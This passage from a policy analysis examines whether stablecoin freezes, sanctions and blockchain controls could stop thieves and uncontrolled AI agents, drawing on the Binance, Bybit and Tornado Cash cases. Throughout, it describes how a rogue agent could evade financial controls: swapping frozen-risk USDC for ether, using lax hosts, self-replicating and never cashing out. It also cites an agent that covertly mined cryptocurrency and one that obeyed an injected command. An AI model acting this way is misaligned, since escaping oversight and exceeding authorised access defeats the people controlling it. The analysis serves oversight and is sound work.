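By 00:30 UTC, issuers had frozen about $2.66 billion in dollar tokens, and at least $733 million had escaped by the four routes. So at least $3.4 billion of the theft, or 53.4%, was in tokens that an issuer could freeze, and issuers froze about 78.4% of that. This works out to 42% of the whole theft, which matches TRM Labs' count that night. The estimate is rough because the list of escapes may leave out smaller sums.

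If the issuers had frozen every dollar token the instant the attackers took it, they would have stopped a little over half of the theft. The rest was in cryptocurrency they had no power over, so speed was not the main limit.

### Bybit, Drift and Bitget

Thieves stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit in two transactions on February 21, 2025, according to the market data site Coin360. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* describes the stolen money as Ethereum tokens, while Novaknown says it was almost all ether. About $43 million, or 3% of the stolen money, ended up frozen. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, put the share at 3.8%. The thieves later hid more than $1 billion of the rest from investigators.

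Bybit announced the theft the same day, and the industry knew within hours. The quick warning did little good because issuers could freeze almost none of the stolen assets.

In the April 2026 theft from Drift, by contrast, much of the money at stake had an issuer. Coin360 puts Drift's loss at $285 million. Over the following hours, the thief moved USDC through Circle's cross-chain service, though estimates of the amount vary. That service destroys USDC on one blockchain and creates the same amount on another, so Circle's own systems handled the stolen money, but Circle did not freeze it.

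Circle defended itself by citing its policy of freezing only under a legal order. The main objection, as Weeks and Kharif state it, is that the process is so slow that a judge's decision could come too late to matter. The critics are right about speed, since a thief who needs a few hours will usually finish before a court rules. Circle's concern about arbitrary freezes still matters, but waiting for an order gives up most of the chance of stopping a theft in progress.

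In September 2026, thieves robbed the exchange Bitget and swapped most of the stolen money before anyone froze it. The freeze caught only about $318,000. According to Novaknown, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis later found that money from the Binance theft had mixed with money from Bitget. The mixing suggests that the same group was behind both thefts.

### What explains the differences

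| Theft | What the thieves took | When a freeze came | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.34 billion, at least half in tokens with an issuer | 56 minutes after the theft began | $2.85 billion (45%) |
| Bitget, September 2026 | Tokens that the thieves could swap for others | After they had swapped most of the money | About $318,000 |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285 million, including USDC | Not during the hours when the thief was moving USDC | None of the USDC that moved in those hours |
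| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion, almost all in ether | Too little was freezable for timing to matter much | About $43 million (3%) |

Freezes stopped 3% of the money stolen from Bybit and 45% of the money stolen from Binance. The type of money explains the difference. Binance kept billions of dollars in stablecoins, and the wallet that thieves emptied at Bybit held hardly any. The thieves' skill doesn't explain it, since investigators link TraderTraitor to both thefts and the group is unlikely to have become less skilled in between.

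When thieves steal freezable tokens, how soon someone raises the alarm seems to matter a lot. The Binance attackers had more USDT than they could sell quickly, so Tether could still freeze some of it after almost an hour. With a smaller sum, they might have finished swapping before anyone alerted Tether. Bitget fits this pattern, although it is only one case.

Knowing whom to call also helps. Monahan went straight to Tether without waiting for Binance to announce anything. Binance then set up a response team that grew to about 100 people worldwide and worked with the FBI and the US Secret Service, which is more help than most victims could get in a single night.

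The effect of the issuer's policy is harder to isolate. Circle let stolen USDC move for hours in April but froze $823 million within an hour in October. The looser policy it adopted in May may have helped, but the Binance theft was also more than 20 times as large, and the US government was asking for help. Circle might not act as quickly today for a victim who had lost $5 million.

Another theft suggests that smaller requests can get a slower response. Hackers robbed the South Korean exchange Upbit in November 2025, and some of the money ended up in accounts at Binance. CryptoPotato's *Binance Criticized Over Limited Response to Upbit Hack* describes a Korean broadcaster's report that police and Upbit asked Binance to freeze tokens worth 470 million won (about $320,000). Binance froze about 17% of that amount, saying it needed to check the facts further, and told the authorities about 15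 hours after the request. Binance disputes that it was slow or did too little. This was a different kind of freeze, because Binance was acting on accounts it ran for customers, but it still contrasts sharply with the help Binance received a year later.

### How far a misbehaving agent resembles a thief

If an agent steals money, these cases apply to it fairly directly. Someone is missing the money, and investigators can trace it from the victim's address. But an agent can also do harm with money that nobody is missing, such as its own earnings.

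A misbehaving agent's spending would be much harder to notice than a large theft. Binance lost billions of dollars from wallets that many people were watching, and it still took 33 minutes for anyone to alert Tether. Agents' payments are tiny by comparison, so someone might report them only after the harm is done, if at all.

An issuer would also have less reason to freeze an agent's money than a thief's. Theft is plainly a crime, and the owner can confirm within minutes that the transfers were unauthorised. If an agent pays a cloud company, someone would have to convince Tether or Circle that a legal payment was part of something dangerous, possibly without a victim, a police report or a large sum to attract attention. The 23 minutes between Monahan's message and the first freeze is therefore close to a best case, and it would be unreasonable to expect the same speed for an agent with $2,000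 and no known victim.

That agent could also swap its money for ether faster than the thieves did, without being cleverer or better prepared. The size of their haul slowed the Binance attackers, and they lost about 12% on the USDT they sold for ether. An agent with $2,000 in USDC could swap all of it in a single transaction, normally within seconds and for a fee of well under 1%.

A freeze could work better against an agent in two respects, though. One is the type of money. At least half of what thieves took from Binance was freezable, whereas agents' visible payments are almost all in USDC. If a misbehaving agent kept all its money in USDC, a timely freeze could stop nearly all of it, so the Bybit result is weak evidence of how well a freeze would work against such an agent.

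A misbehaving agent may also not expect a freeze. A thief knows from the start that people will come after the money, but an agent that is misbehaving because of a bug has no reason to hide anything. A freeze that took three days could still catch all of its money, so the record of thefts probably understates how well freezes would work against such an agent.

Investigators also get a second chance to stop most thieves, who eventually want ordinary money and have to take their cryptocurrency somewhere that will exchange it. They may not get that chance with an agent, which never has to cash out if it spends its ether directly on computing. In EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs says that further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it. Binance has also obtained a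 worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, which can help years later if a thief tries to cash out at a company that obeys the court. The order lists about 26,000 wallets and covers up to $6.5 billion, according to 채 (2026), in *바이낸스, 동결명령 전에 63억 4,000만 달러 먼저 투입…엔지니어 노트북이 뚫렸다*. That sum is a ceiling, not an amount recovered.

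## Who can order a freeze, and what sanctions have achieved

In the Binance theft, Tether and Circle had clear legal reasons to freeze the money. A payment company may be able to freeze a misbehaving agent's money but have no right or duty to do so.

### Four legal grounds for a freeze

The times in this table are typical ones, not legal limits.

| Ground | Who decides | How long it takes | What proof it needs |
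|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The payment company | Seconds to days | Whatever the contract says, which is often just the company's own suspicion |
| Criminal investigation | Usually a judge, when police or prosecutors apply | Hours to weeks | In the US, probable cause to link the money to a crime; in England, reasonable grounds to suspect a link |
| Civil lawsuit | A judge, when a person or company brings a claim | Hours to days if urgent | In England, a good arguable case and a real risk that the money will disappear |
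| Sanctions | A government, without a court | Weeks or months to prepare, but companies must obey as soon as the government publishes the decision | Evidence that the target meets the criteria for sanctions, some of which may be secret |

Terms of service are the quickest and broadest ground for a freeze, because no one outside the company has to agree. Bank customers have a contract with their bank. A stablecoin issuer's contractual right to freeze is less clear, because most holders bought their tokens from an exchange or another person and never dealt with the issuer.

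A civil lawsuit requires a legal claim, such as breach of contract, but not a crime. English courts usually make the person asking for a freeze promise to pay for any damage it causes if the freeze turns out to be wrong, which discourages careless requests. Police and sanctions authorities generally don't make this promise.

Sanctions can require a company to freeze money without an order about a particular account. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, publishes a list of targets, and US companies must block any of the targets' property that they hold. A company can be fined even if it didn't know it was dealing with a target. According to King & Spalding's *Stablecoin Issuers as Banks*, OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property involving stablecoins from January 2015 to November 2025, while FinCEN received about 55,000 reports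 of suspicious activity involving them, more than nine times as many.

### What US law will require of stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, takes effect on January 18, 2027. The law allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if the company can and will obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn (permanently destroy) or stop the transfer of its tokens. The order must identify the tokens or account with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal, according to Sphinx's *Stablecoin Compliance Requirements Under the GENIUS Act*.

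Regulators are filling in the details separately. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) describes an October rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The rule covers reserves and redemption, among other things, but leaves money laundering and sanctions for later. The most detailed text on freezes is FinCEN and OFAC's April proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). A final version would take effect 12 months after the agencies issue it.

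Four parts of the proposal matter for agents:

- A wallet address counts as an account, so an order can identify an agent's money without naming anyone.
- Issuers must be able to freeze tokens held by people who have never been their customers. The agencies believe most crime involving stablecoins happens in transfers between such people.
- An issuer doesn't have to judge for itself whether a payment is illegal, and doesn't have to freeze money when no law or order requires it.
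- Issuers must comply with every term of an order, including deadlines. US courts regularly order issuers to burn tokens and reissue the same amount to a government wallet. Circle's contract can't currently destroy tokens at someone else's address, so Circle may have to change its code.

The proposal is stricter about sanctions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that an issuer would legally "control" tokens through its smart contract even after selling them, so it would have to block any tokens that a sanctions target held or risk penalties. The firm finds it unclear how an issuer could recognise a target whose address isn't on OFAC's list.

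These rules would help with authority and execution but do little for detection or attribution. FinCEN and OFAC decided against making issuers report suspicious transfers between other people, because issuers often can't tell who is behind a transfer or what it is for. A June proposal would also limit issuers' identity checks to their direct customers, and it rejects checks on every token holder as unfeasible (Sanneh 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). An agent that earns USDC from its own customers could use it without Circle ever checking who runs the agent.

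*Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, though this raises new questions about stablecoins from foreign issuers. The Act also requires foreign issuers to be able to obey lawful orders, but the April proposal applies only to US issuers. It would therefore not cover Tether, the largest issuer, which is based in El Salvador.

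### European rules and the Task Force's advice

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. Issuers of stablecoins tied to one currency must be licensed as banks or electronic money institutions and must redeem tokens at face value. Unlike the GENIUS Act, MiCA doesn't require issuers to be able to freeze tokens in anyone's wallet. National regulators can suspend trading in a token and, in cases of market abuse, ask for assets to be frozen. Other freezes in the EU usually rest on sanctions law, which requires companies to freeze the funds of listed people, or on national criminal law.

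The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants issuers to have stronger controls. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) calls direct transfers between self-custody wallets a key weakness, because no company checks them. It also found cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without exchanging them for ordinary money. An AI agent could buy computing power the same way. The report says there is little data on how common such purchases are, and its advice isn't binding.

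FATF recommends that countries require issuers to be able to freeze, burn or withdraw tokens that other people hold. Where appropriate, issuers could also build deny-lists, which block dangerous addresses, and allow-lists, which let only approved addresses pay, into their tokens' code. Tether and Circle already have deny-lists.

An allow-list would be far more effective against agents than a deny-list, which an agent can evade by creating a new address and using it until someone finds it. Under an allow-list, a new address wouldn't work until a company approved it, so the agent would need a person to vouch for it or a way to deceive the company. But every honest user would need approval too, and stablecoins would lose much of what attracted agent developers to them.

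### When an agent has not clearly committed a crime

Suppose an agent earns USDC by selling software and spends the money on servers to run copies of itself. Its operator has disappeared. No customer has lost money, and the server companies are happy with the payments, but safety researchers think the agent is becoming dangerous.

Police would need to suspect a crime before asking a judge for a freeze. A civil freeze would require someone with a claim against the operator or the money. Sanctions are also poorly suited to this. The main US sanctions law requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and it covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An agent that an American set up in Ohio would probably fall outside it.

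Without a legal order, a freeze would depend on the issuer's terms of service. Tether could decide under its terms that a freeze was prudent, but Circle's policy is to wait for a legal order. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to obey such orders but doesn't create new grounds for issuing them. A government could order a freeze under general emergency powers, as Canada did in 2022, but Canadian courts later ruled that it had acted unlawfully.

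Even when an agent's actions look like a crime, a freeze that depends on proving one would be harder to justify than a freeze against a human fraudster. Fraud, for example, normally requires an intention to deceive. If an agent starts a pyramid scheme that its operator neither wanted nor knew about, prosecutors may struggle to show that any person had that intention. Victims could still sue, and a judge might accept that the scheme justified a freeze while investigators looked for the operator.

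A new law could fill this gap by allowing a freeze based on the danger an agent poses, even if no one has committed a crime. Denton's proposed emergency powers would do something like this. The law would have to define danger narrowly, because renting servers and running many copies of a program are ordinary business activities. One possible test is whether an agent kept running after its operator or a court had ordered it to stop.

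### Whom the order names

An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, sign a contract or be a defendant. Allen and colleagues discuss this problem in their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic research group. US financial rules have mostly applied to businesses that exchange or transmit cryptocurrency for others. People who spend their own cryptocurrency are "users" and don't need to register. An agent that pays other agents from a self-custody wallet may never deal with a business that has to follow these rules.

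Regulators have widened these rules before. In 2019, FinCEN said that services that hide where cryptocurrency came from can count as money transmitters. The prosecutions of developers of Tornado Cash, one such service, depended on the argument that they had kept a business running, not merely written its code. The same argument could apply to someone who maintains an agent. But Allen and colleagues conclude that it's unclear whom the authorities could act against if an agent pays for, sets up and runs a service itself, and no human directs the payments.

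A freeze can avoid part of this problem, because courts don't always need a name:

- **Unknown defendants.** English courts have granted orders against "persons unknown" in cryptocurrency cases since 2019. In 2022, a New York court let lawyers for LCX, an exchange that hackers had robbed, deliver legal papers by sending the hackers' wallet a token with a link to them. Circle blocked about $1.3 million of USDC in that case.
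- **The money itself.** US prosecutors can bring a case against property. In June 2025 they did this to take about $225 million in USDT that they linked to investment scams. Anyone who claimed to own the money could come forward.

With these methods, prosecutors can take money without identifying its owner, but they still have to connect it to an offence. An order against unknown people also assumes that such people exist.

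Some legal scholars have proposed giving blockchain systems legal personality, and Allen and colleagues suggest this might extend to agents. A court could then name the agent in an order. But an issuer needs only an address to freeze funds, so naming the agent would add little unless the law also required the agent to have a human representative who could answer for it.

### Code that nobody owns

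*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court ruling from November 2024, concerns a sanctions target with no owner. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that pool many people's deposits so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022. The sanctioned addresses included at least 20 contracts that no one could change or remove, because more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently gave up control of them.

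Six of the mixer's users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The sanctions law lets the government block "property", and the appeals court agreed with the users that the mixer's unchangeable contracts weren't property because no one could own them or stop anyone else from using them. A lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. It acknowledged that its ruling left a gap in the law and said Congress would have to fill it.

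Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* that the ruling doesn't extend to contracts that someone can still change. The court also left open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC can sanction.

This ruling would give an agent's money little protection. People can own USDC, and Circle can stop them from using it, so USDC is property in the court's sense. The ruling would matter more if the government tried to sanction an unchangeable smart contract that an agent had created, such as the pyramid scheme Marino and Juels describe. The agent's tokens could raise a different problem, because if no one owns or controls the agent, it's hard to say which foreign national has an interest in them.

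### Faster temporary holds

One answer to slow courts is to let officials or companies hold money for a short time while they gather evidence. Several governments have adopted or considered this:

- In the UK, banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days since October 2024. They must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer.
- An EU directive will let national financial intelligence units suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and an account for up to five. Countries have until July 2027 to put it into their own laws.
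- In July 2025, a White House working group suggested a US law to protect companies that voluntarily hold cryptocurrency during a short investigation. A Senate draft from January 2026 included holds of up to 30 days without a court order.

The case for holds is strongest when money is moving quickly. In the Binance theft, waiting for a judge would probably have let the thieves sell much more of their USDT. A hold also does less harm to an innocent owner than a freeze that lasts months.

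The objection to freezes is that people lose access to their money before anyone has heard their side. Bits of Blocks' *Deep freeze* warns that unlimited freezing powers could turn issuers into censors and create single points of failure. It uses Circle's block of 16 business wallets in March 2026 to illustrate the risk that a freeze in a civil dispute could leave users with no legal or practical way to get their money. Because an issuer can freeze an address without knowing who owns it, officials may not know whom they are hurting. Repeated extensions could also turn a short hold into a long freeze without a trial.

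If an agent's wallet is frozen, an honest operator can come forward, explain the payments and get the money back before the hold expires. If no one comes forward, officials may have learned nothing that would persuade a judge to extend the hold. Releasing the money automatically when it expires would let an uncontrolled agent resume spending. Keeping the money frozen until someone claims it would stop the agent for longer, but would also punish owners who hadn't noticed the hold or couldn't afford a lawyer. A reasonable compromise would be a short hold that only a judge can extend, with the lack of a known operator counting as evidence for extending it.

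### Tether's $344 million freeze

Sanctions are the strongest test of how much freezes can achieve, because governments use them against large targets for years and can punish companies that don't cooperate. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million of USDT at two addresses. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* reports that Tether acted with OFAC and US law enforcement after the US government shared information that helped identify the addresses.

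By then, Tether, which is based in El Salvador, had frozen more than $4.4 billion, including over $2.1 billion in connection with US law enforcement. This suggests that a government can get foreign issuers to freeze funds even when its courts have limited power over them.

The $344 million freeze shows that a government and an issuer can take a very large sum out of use without the holder's key. It is much weaker evidence that the holder had to stop what it was doing, because that would depend on what other money it had. Sanctions targets find ways to keep spending. According to PYMNTS, the Task Force's report cites Iranian actors linked to the Revolutionary Guard who used stablecoins and other digital assets to pay for drone parts.

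### Tornado Cash under sanctions

When OFAC sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, the Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Circle blocked the listed addresses within hours, but they held only about $75,000 of USDC. Most of the money in the mixer was ether, which no one could freeze.

The money flowing into Tornado Cash still fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions, according to Chainalysis. The mixer's main website went offline, and many people who had used it for privacy didn't want to break the law. Those already hiding illegal activity were the most willing to keep using it.

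The effect weakened over time. Tornado Cash received about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, according to the data firm Flipside. Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers returned to it in March 2024, a few months after police seized Sinbad, another mixer they used. Police could shut down Sinbad because it had operators and servers, but no one could shut down Tornado Cash. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, four months after the *Van Loon* ruling.

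Sanctions that can't freeze a target's money can still reduce the number of people who deal with the target. This would affect an agent that sells services to law-abiding customers much more than one that sells to criminals or buys from sellers that don't check sanctions lists.

### Garantex and its successors

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange that operated mainly from Moscow. OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022, but it stayed in business for almost three more years. The US Justice Department says Garantex processed at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency from 2019 onwards, and that it kept changing its wallet addresses so that other companies wouldn't recognise them.

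On March 6, 2025, Tether froze about $28 million of USDT in Garantex's wallets, and the exchange suspended all its services. US, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers in the same operation. The frozen money was about 0.03% of everything Garantex had processed, so the amount alone doesn't explain why the exchange stopped. Garantex depended on USDT and had just learned that Tether could find its wallets. Losing its servers would probably have forced it to close, at least temporarily, even without the freeze.

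Garantex's associates had registered a replacement exchange, Grinex, in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, before the freeze. In early 2025, a Kyrgyz company launched A7A5, a stablecoin whose value follows the Russian rouble. It is backed by roubles held at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank already under sanctions. According to the US Treasury, Garantex moved customers to Grinex and used A7A5 to give them back the value of their frozen deposits.

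Chainalysis counted more than $93 billion in transactions of the new token, A7A5, in less than a year, nearly as much as Garantex had processed in about six years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the same tokens can change hands many times, and only about $500 million of A7A5 was in circulation. FXStreet reports that, by Chainalysis' count, criminal addresses received 161% more cryptocurrency in 2025 than in 2024, mostly because sanctions targets received much more. Part of that increase may be due to governments adding more names to their sanctions lists.

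Further sanctions had some effect. The United States sanctioned Grinex and the company behind A7A5 in August 2025, and the EU banned transactions in the token that autumn. The Financial Times reported that the token's administrators then destroyed more than $400 million of A7A5 in wallets linked to Grinex and created the same amount in a new wallet. Tether uses the same technique to return stolen money, but here it helped distance the tokens from a sanctioned exchange. Elliptic later found that daily transactions in A7A5 had fallen from a peak of more than $1.5 billion to about $500 million. The target had rebuilt, but fewer companies were willing to deal with it.

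### Whether an agent could find partners

Garantex could rebuild because other people gained from keeping it going. Its customers wanted their deposits back and a way to pay foreign suppliers. A state bank was willing to hold roubles for the new token, and the Russian government had no interest in helping the United States. Garantex's staff had also prepared for trouble months in advance.

An agent would have to offer its partners something comparable. A government or criminal gang might shelter an agent that was good at hacking or fraud. Most agents that misbehave because of a bug would have no such partners and no plan to find any, so a freeze should work better against them than it did against Garantex.

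An agent needs much less help than an exchange does. Garantex had to keep thousands of customers and a supply of roubles. An agent with some bitcoin might need only one server company that doesn't ask questions, and it could contact hundreds of them in a day.

Such a partner could easily cheat the agent. A smart contract can ensure that two parties exchange tokens fairly, but it can't guarantee that a server will stay on. Whoever runs the server may be able to copy the agent's secret key and take its money, and the agent can't go to the police. It could spread itself across several companies to reduce the risk, but that would cost more and give investigators more places to look.

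Finding a partner would also give the authorities a person or company to name in an order. They could freeze the partner's bank accounts or impose sanctions, even if they couldn't reach the agent's wallet. This would put real pressure on a hosting company in Germany, but very little on one in a country that refuses to cooperate.

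## Cryptocurrency that no company can freeze

A court can order Circle to block an address that holds USDC, but no company could carry out the same order for bitcoin or ether. Neither coin has an issuer, and no one has special power over the record of who owns what, so no one could freeze the bitcoin and ether stolen from Binance. Banks, card issuers and stablecoin issuers would also be unable to freeze an agent's savings in bitcoin or ether.

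### Why a valid signature is enough

To pay in bitcoin, a wallet writes a message that names the coins and the recipient, signs it with the secret key, and sends it to the computers that run the network. Each computer checks that the signature matches the coins and that the owner hasn't already spent them. A miner then adds the payment to a batch called a block, and a new block joins the permanent record about every ten minutes. On Ethereum, validators, who put up ether as a deposit, take turns producing a block every 12 seconds.

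The USDT contract also checks whether Tether has blocked the sender. The rules for bitcoin and ether include no list of blocked addresses, so an authority cannot block a sender this way.

A miner or validator can still leave a payment out of a block, but someone else produces the next block, and the payment needs only one willing producer. To stop it for good, producers with most of the network's power would have to reject every block that contained it. Marino and Juels say that majority control is hard to get and that no one can halt payments without it.

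### Assets with some control

Other assets fall somewhere between USDC, which Circle can block at any address, and bitcoin.

| Asset | Who could stop a holder from paying |
|---|---|
| USDC or USDT | The issuer |
| Dai, a stablecoin backed by other assets | No one directly, but Circle could freeze any USDC in its reserves |
| Ether on Arbitrum | Arbitrum's Security Council |
| Ether on Ethereum | Only a majority of validators, by rejecting other validators' blocks |
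| Bitcoin | Only miners with most of the computing power, by rejecting other miners' blocks |
| Monero, a privacy coin | As with bitcoin, but outsiders can't see who is paying whom |

People create Dai by depositing other assets as security. At times in 2022, Circle's USDC made up more than half of its backing. If Circle froze that reserve, holders could still send each other Dai, but Dai would lose much of its value. A similar loss occurred in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed with $3.3 billion of Circle's money on deposit. USDC briefly fell below a dollar, and Dai fell with it to about 90 cents. Freezing the reserve to stop one agent would hurt everyone who held Dai, so it is hardly a usable control. Some smaller stablecoins accept only ether as backing, which removes Circle's influence but leaves them dependent on the price of ether.

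Privacy coins such as Monero hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. This makes it harder to trace funds to an agent, as well as to freeze them. Exchanges have responded by dropping these coins. Binance stopped trading Monero in February 2024, and EU rules will bar exchanges from handling privacy coins starting in July 2027. An agent could receive Monero safely but would have fewer places to use it.

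### When block producers filtered payments

The best evidence on whether block producers can stop payments comes from Ethereum after August 2022, when OFAC sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash. Most Ethereum validators get their blocks from specialist companies called builders, through go-betweens called relays. Some large builders and relays began leaving out payments that involved the sanctioned addresses.

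If a share *f* of blocks comes from producers who leave a payment out, and the producers take turns at random, the payment waits on average for

1 / (1 − *f*) blocks.

| Share of blocks that leave the payment out | Average wait on Ethereum | Average wait on Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 46% | 22 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 80% | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 17 hours |

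Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the same estimate in a call that August, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*. He said that even if 80% of validators filtered payments, the others would include them after five blocks on average, or about a minute.

In the months after the sanctions, producers that intended to comply made 46% of Ethereum's blocks. The average wait for a Tornado Cash payment rose from about 16 seconds in August to about 29 seconds in November, roughly the increase the formula predicts. Of the blocks that came through relays, more than 80% initially came from relays that had promised to comply with the sanctions, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023).

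Every relay that promised to comply still let some sanctioned payments through, although far fewer than other relays did. Such payments appeared in 0.21% of the blocks from Flashbots, which filtered, and in more than 14% of those from Manifold. Flashbots also took two days to update its list of blocked addresses after OFAC added new ones on November 8, 2022.

Filtering then declined. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reports that the share of compliant blocks fell from 80% in November 2022 to 27%, as more than 60% of validators came to use relays that didn't filter. The end of the sanctions in March 2025 removed the main reason for filtering. By July 2026, *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) described inclusion on Ethereum as "rarely in question" and the delay as what matters.

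Block building is still concentrated. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders assembled more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025. If both refused an agent's payments, each payment would still go through after a minute or so, even though this concentration looks like the kind of chokepoint Denton describes. The delay wouldn't matter to an agent paying for a server, but it might matter to a thief racing to sell stolen tokens.

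Bribing block producers could in theory stop a payment where sanctions didn't. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that in late 2025, a bribe of about €0.10 per block would have been enough to keep out the median payment, or about €720 a day at 7,200 blocks a day. But they assume that every producer takes any profitable bribe, and a single producer who refused would let the payment through. The bribe needed also rises with the tip the sender offers. Ethereum's developers had scheduled a change called FOCIL for late 2026, under which a committee lists payments that a block must include. Spiesberger and Hartenstein estimate that bribing the whole committee would still cost less than €2 per block.

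Bitcoin miners have tried filtering too, on a smaller scale. In May 2021, the American company Marathon mined blocks that left out payments involving sanctioned addresses, but it stopped within the month after other bitcoin users criticized it. In November 2023, the large mining pool F2Pool admitted to filtering and said it would stop. In both cases, other miners could still include the payments.

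### Freezes by a blockchain's operators

On some blockchains, the operators are few enough or powerful enough to stop a payment altogether. On BNB Chain, which Binance launched, only approved builders can offer blocks to validators. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) describes the contents of a block as "already pre-filtered" before they reach the validator. In October 2022, an attacker created 2 million of BNB Chain's coins, worth more than $500 million. The validators halted the whole blockchain, and most of the coins never left it.

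The clearest example of validators freezing particular addresses comes from the Sui blockchain. On May 22, 2025, an attacker used a software bug to take about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. The attacker moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, but within hours Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the attacker's two addresses, which trapped the other $162 million.

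This worked because a payment on Sui needs approval from validators who hold at least two-thirds of the coins that count for voting, so validators with just over a third can block it. On Ethereum, one willing validator can include a payment.

Refusing the attacker's transactions froze the money but didn't return it, so Cetus asked the validators to approve a software change that would move the money without the attacker's signature. Validators with about 91% of the voting power approved it in a vote that ended a week after the theft. The money then went to a wallet jointly controlled by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

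Intervening on Arbitrum, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, takes far fewer people. Any nine of the 12 elected members of its Security Council can change its code in an emergency. In April 2026, thieves took about $290 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether. Two to three days later, the council moved more than 30,000 ether, worth about $70 million, from a thief's address on Arbitrum to another address, where only a further decision by Arbitrum's governing bodies could release the funds. The council had no power over the stolen money on other blockchains. It used its emergency powers again after the Binance theft.

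Whether anyone can freeze ether depends on which network it is on. On Base, for example, Coinbase runs the system that orders payments and could refuse to process an agent's payments. The agent could still submit them through Ethereum, but that takes longer.

Ethereum itself has no council that can move people's ether, but its developers and users once agreed to undo a theft. In 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, and about a month later most users installed new software that returned it. A minority refused and continued with the old record, which survives as Ethereum Classic. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some people called for another reversal, but developers pointed out that the stolen ether had already mixed with thousands of other people's transactions. The DAO's ether had been stuck in a contract for weeks, so people had time to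 debate a reversal.

Bitcoin has no council, and nobody can upgrade its software on other people's behalf. Each person who runs the software decides whether to install a new version, so a freeze would need very wide agreement. In 2019, Binance's chief executive considered asking miners to undo a theft of 7,000 bitcoin but dropped the idea within hours, partly because it would damage bitcoin's reputation. A similar proposal to stop an agent with a few thousand dollars would fail.

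Bitcoin's one weak point is that most miners work through pools, and the two largest pools have at times produced about half of all blocks. A government with authority over enough pools could order them to reject blocks that included certain payments. No government has tried this, and miners could respond by switching to pools in other countries. The price of bitcoin might also fall so far that mining became unprofitable.

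### The disadvantages for an agent

Bitcoin and ether payments are recorded publicly, so investigators can trace them even when they can't stop them. In 2016, hackers took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. More than five years later, about 94,000 of them were still in the wallet the hackers had sent them to. US investigators traced some of the rest to accounts at exchanges, searched an online storage account belonging to one of the thieves, and found the keys to the wallet. In February 2022, they seized the 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion.

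The need to exchange bitcoin for ordinary money made much of the difference in that case. The thieves could send bitcoin to anyone, but converting billions of dollars' worth meant dealing with companies that ask for identity documents and check where the money came from. An agent trying to sell a large amount would have the same trouble, unlike one that spent its coins directly.

Marino and Juels's definition of these control points includes businesses that trade cryptocurrency for goods and services, as well as those that trade it for ordinary money. By that definition, a company that rents an agent a server for cryptocurrency is a control point. But a hosting company has much less reason than an exchange to ask where a customer's money came from, and the law rarely requires it to ask.

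Exchange points also give partial control over how an agent gets coins. Customers can still pay an agent in bitcoin, and an agent with access to computers can mine. Marino and Juels cite a case in which researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to. Newly mined coins have never belonged to an exchange's customer, so no identity check has taken place.

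Price changes make saving in these currencies risky. Bitcoin fell by more than a third between early October and late November 2025. An agent with $2,000 in bitcoin and a $100 monthly bill can pay for 20 months if the price is steady, but for only 13 if the price falls by a third at the start. Stablecoins avoid this problem, so even an agent that expects a freeze has some reason to hold them.

An agent also can't reverse a mistaken payment. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had slipped it a command. A bank might have questioned these payments or recovered some of the money. An unsupervised agent would have no one to ask for help, so theft or error could empty its wallet before any authority noticed the agent.

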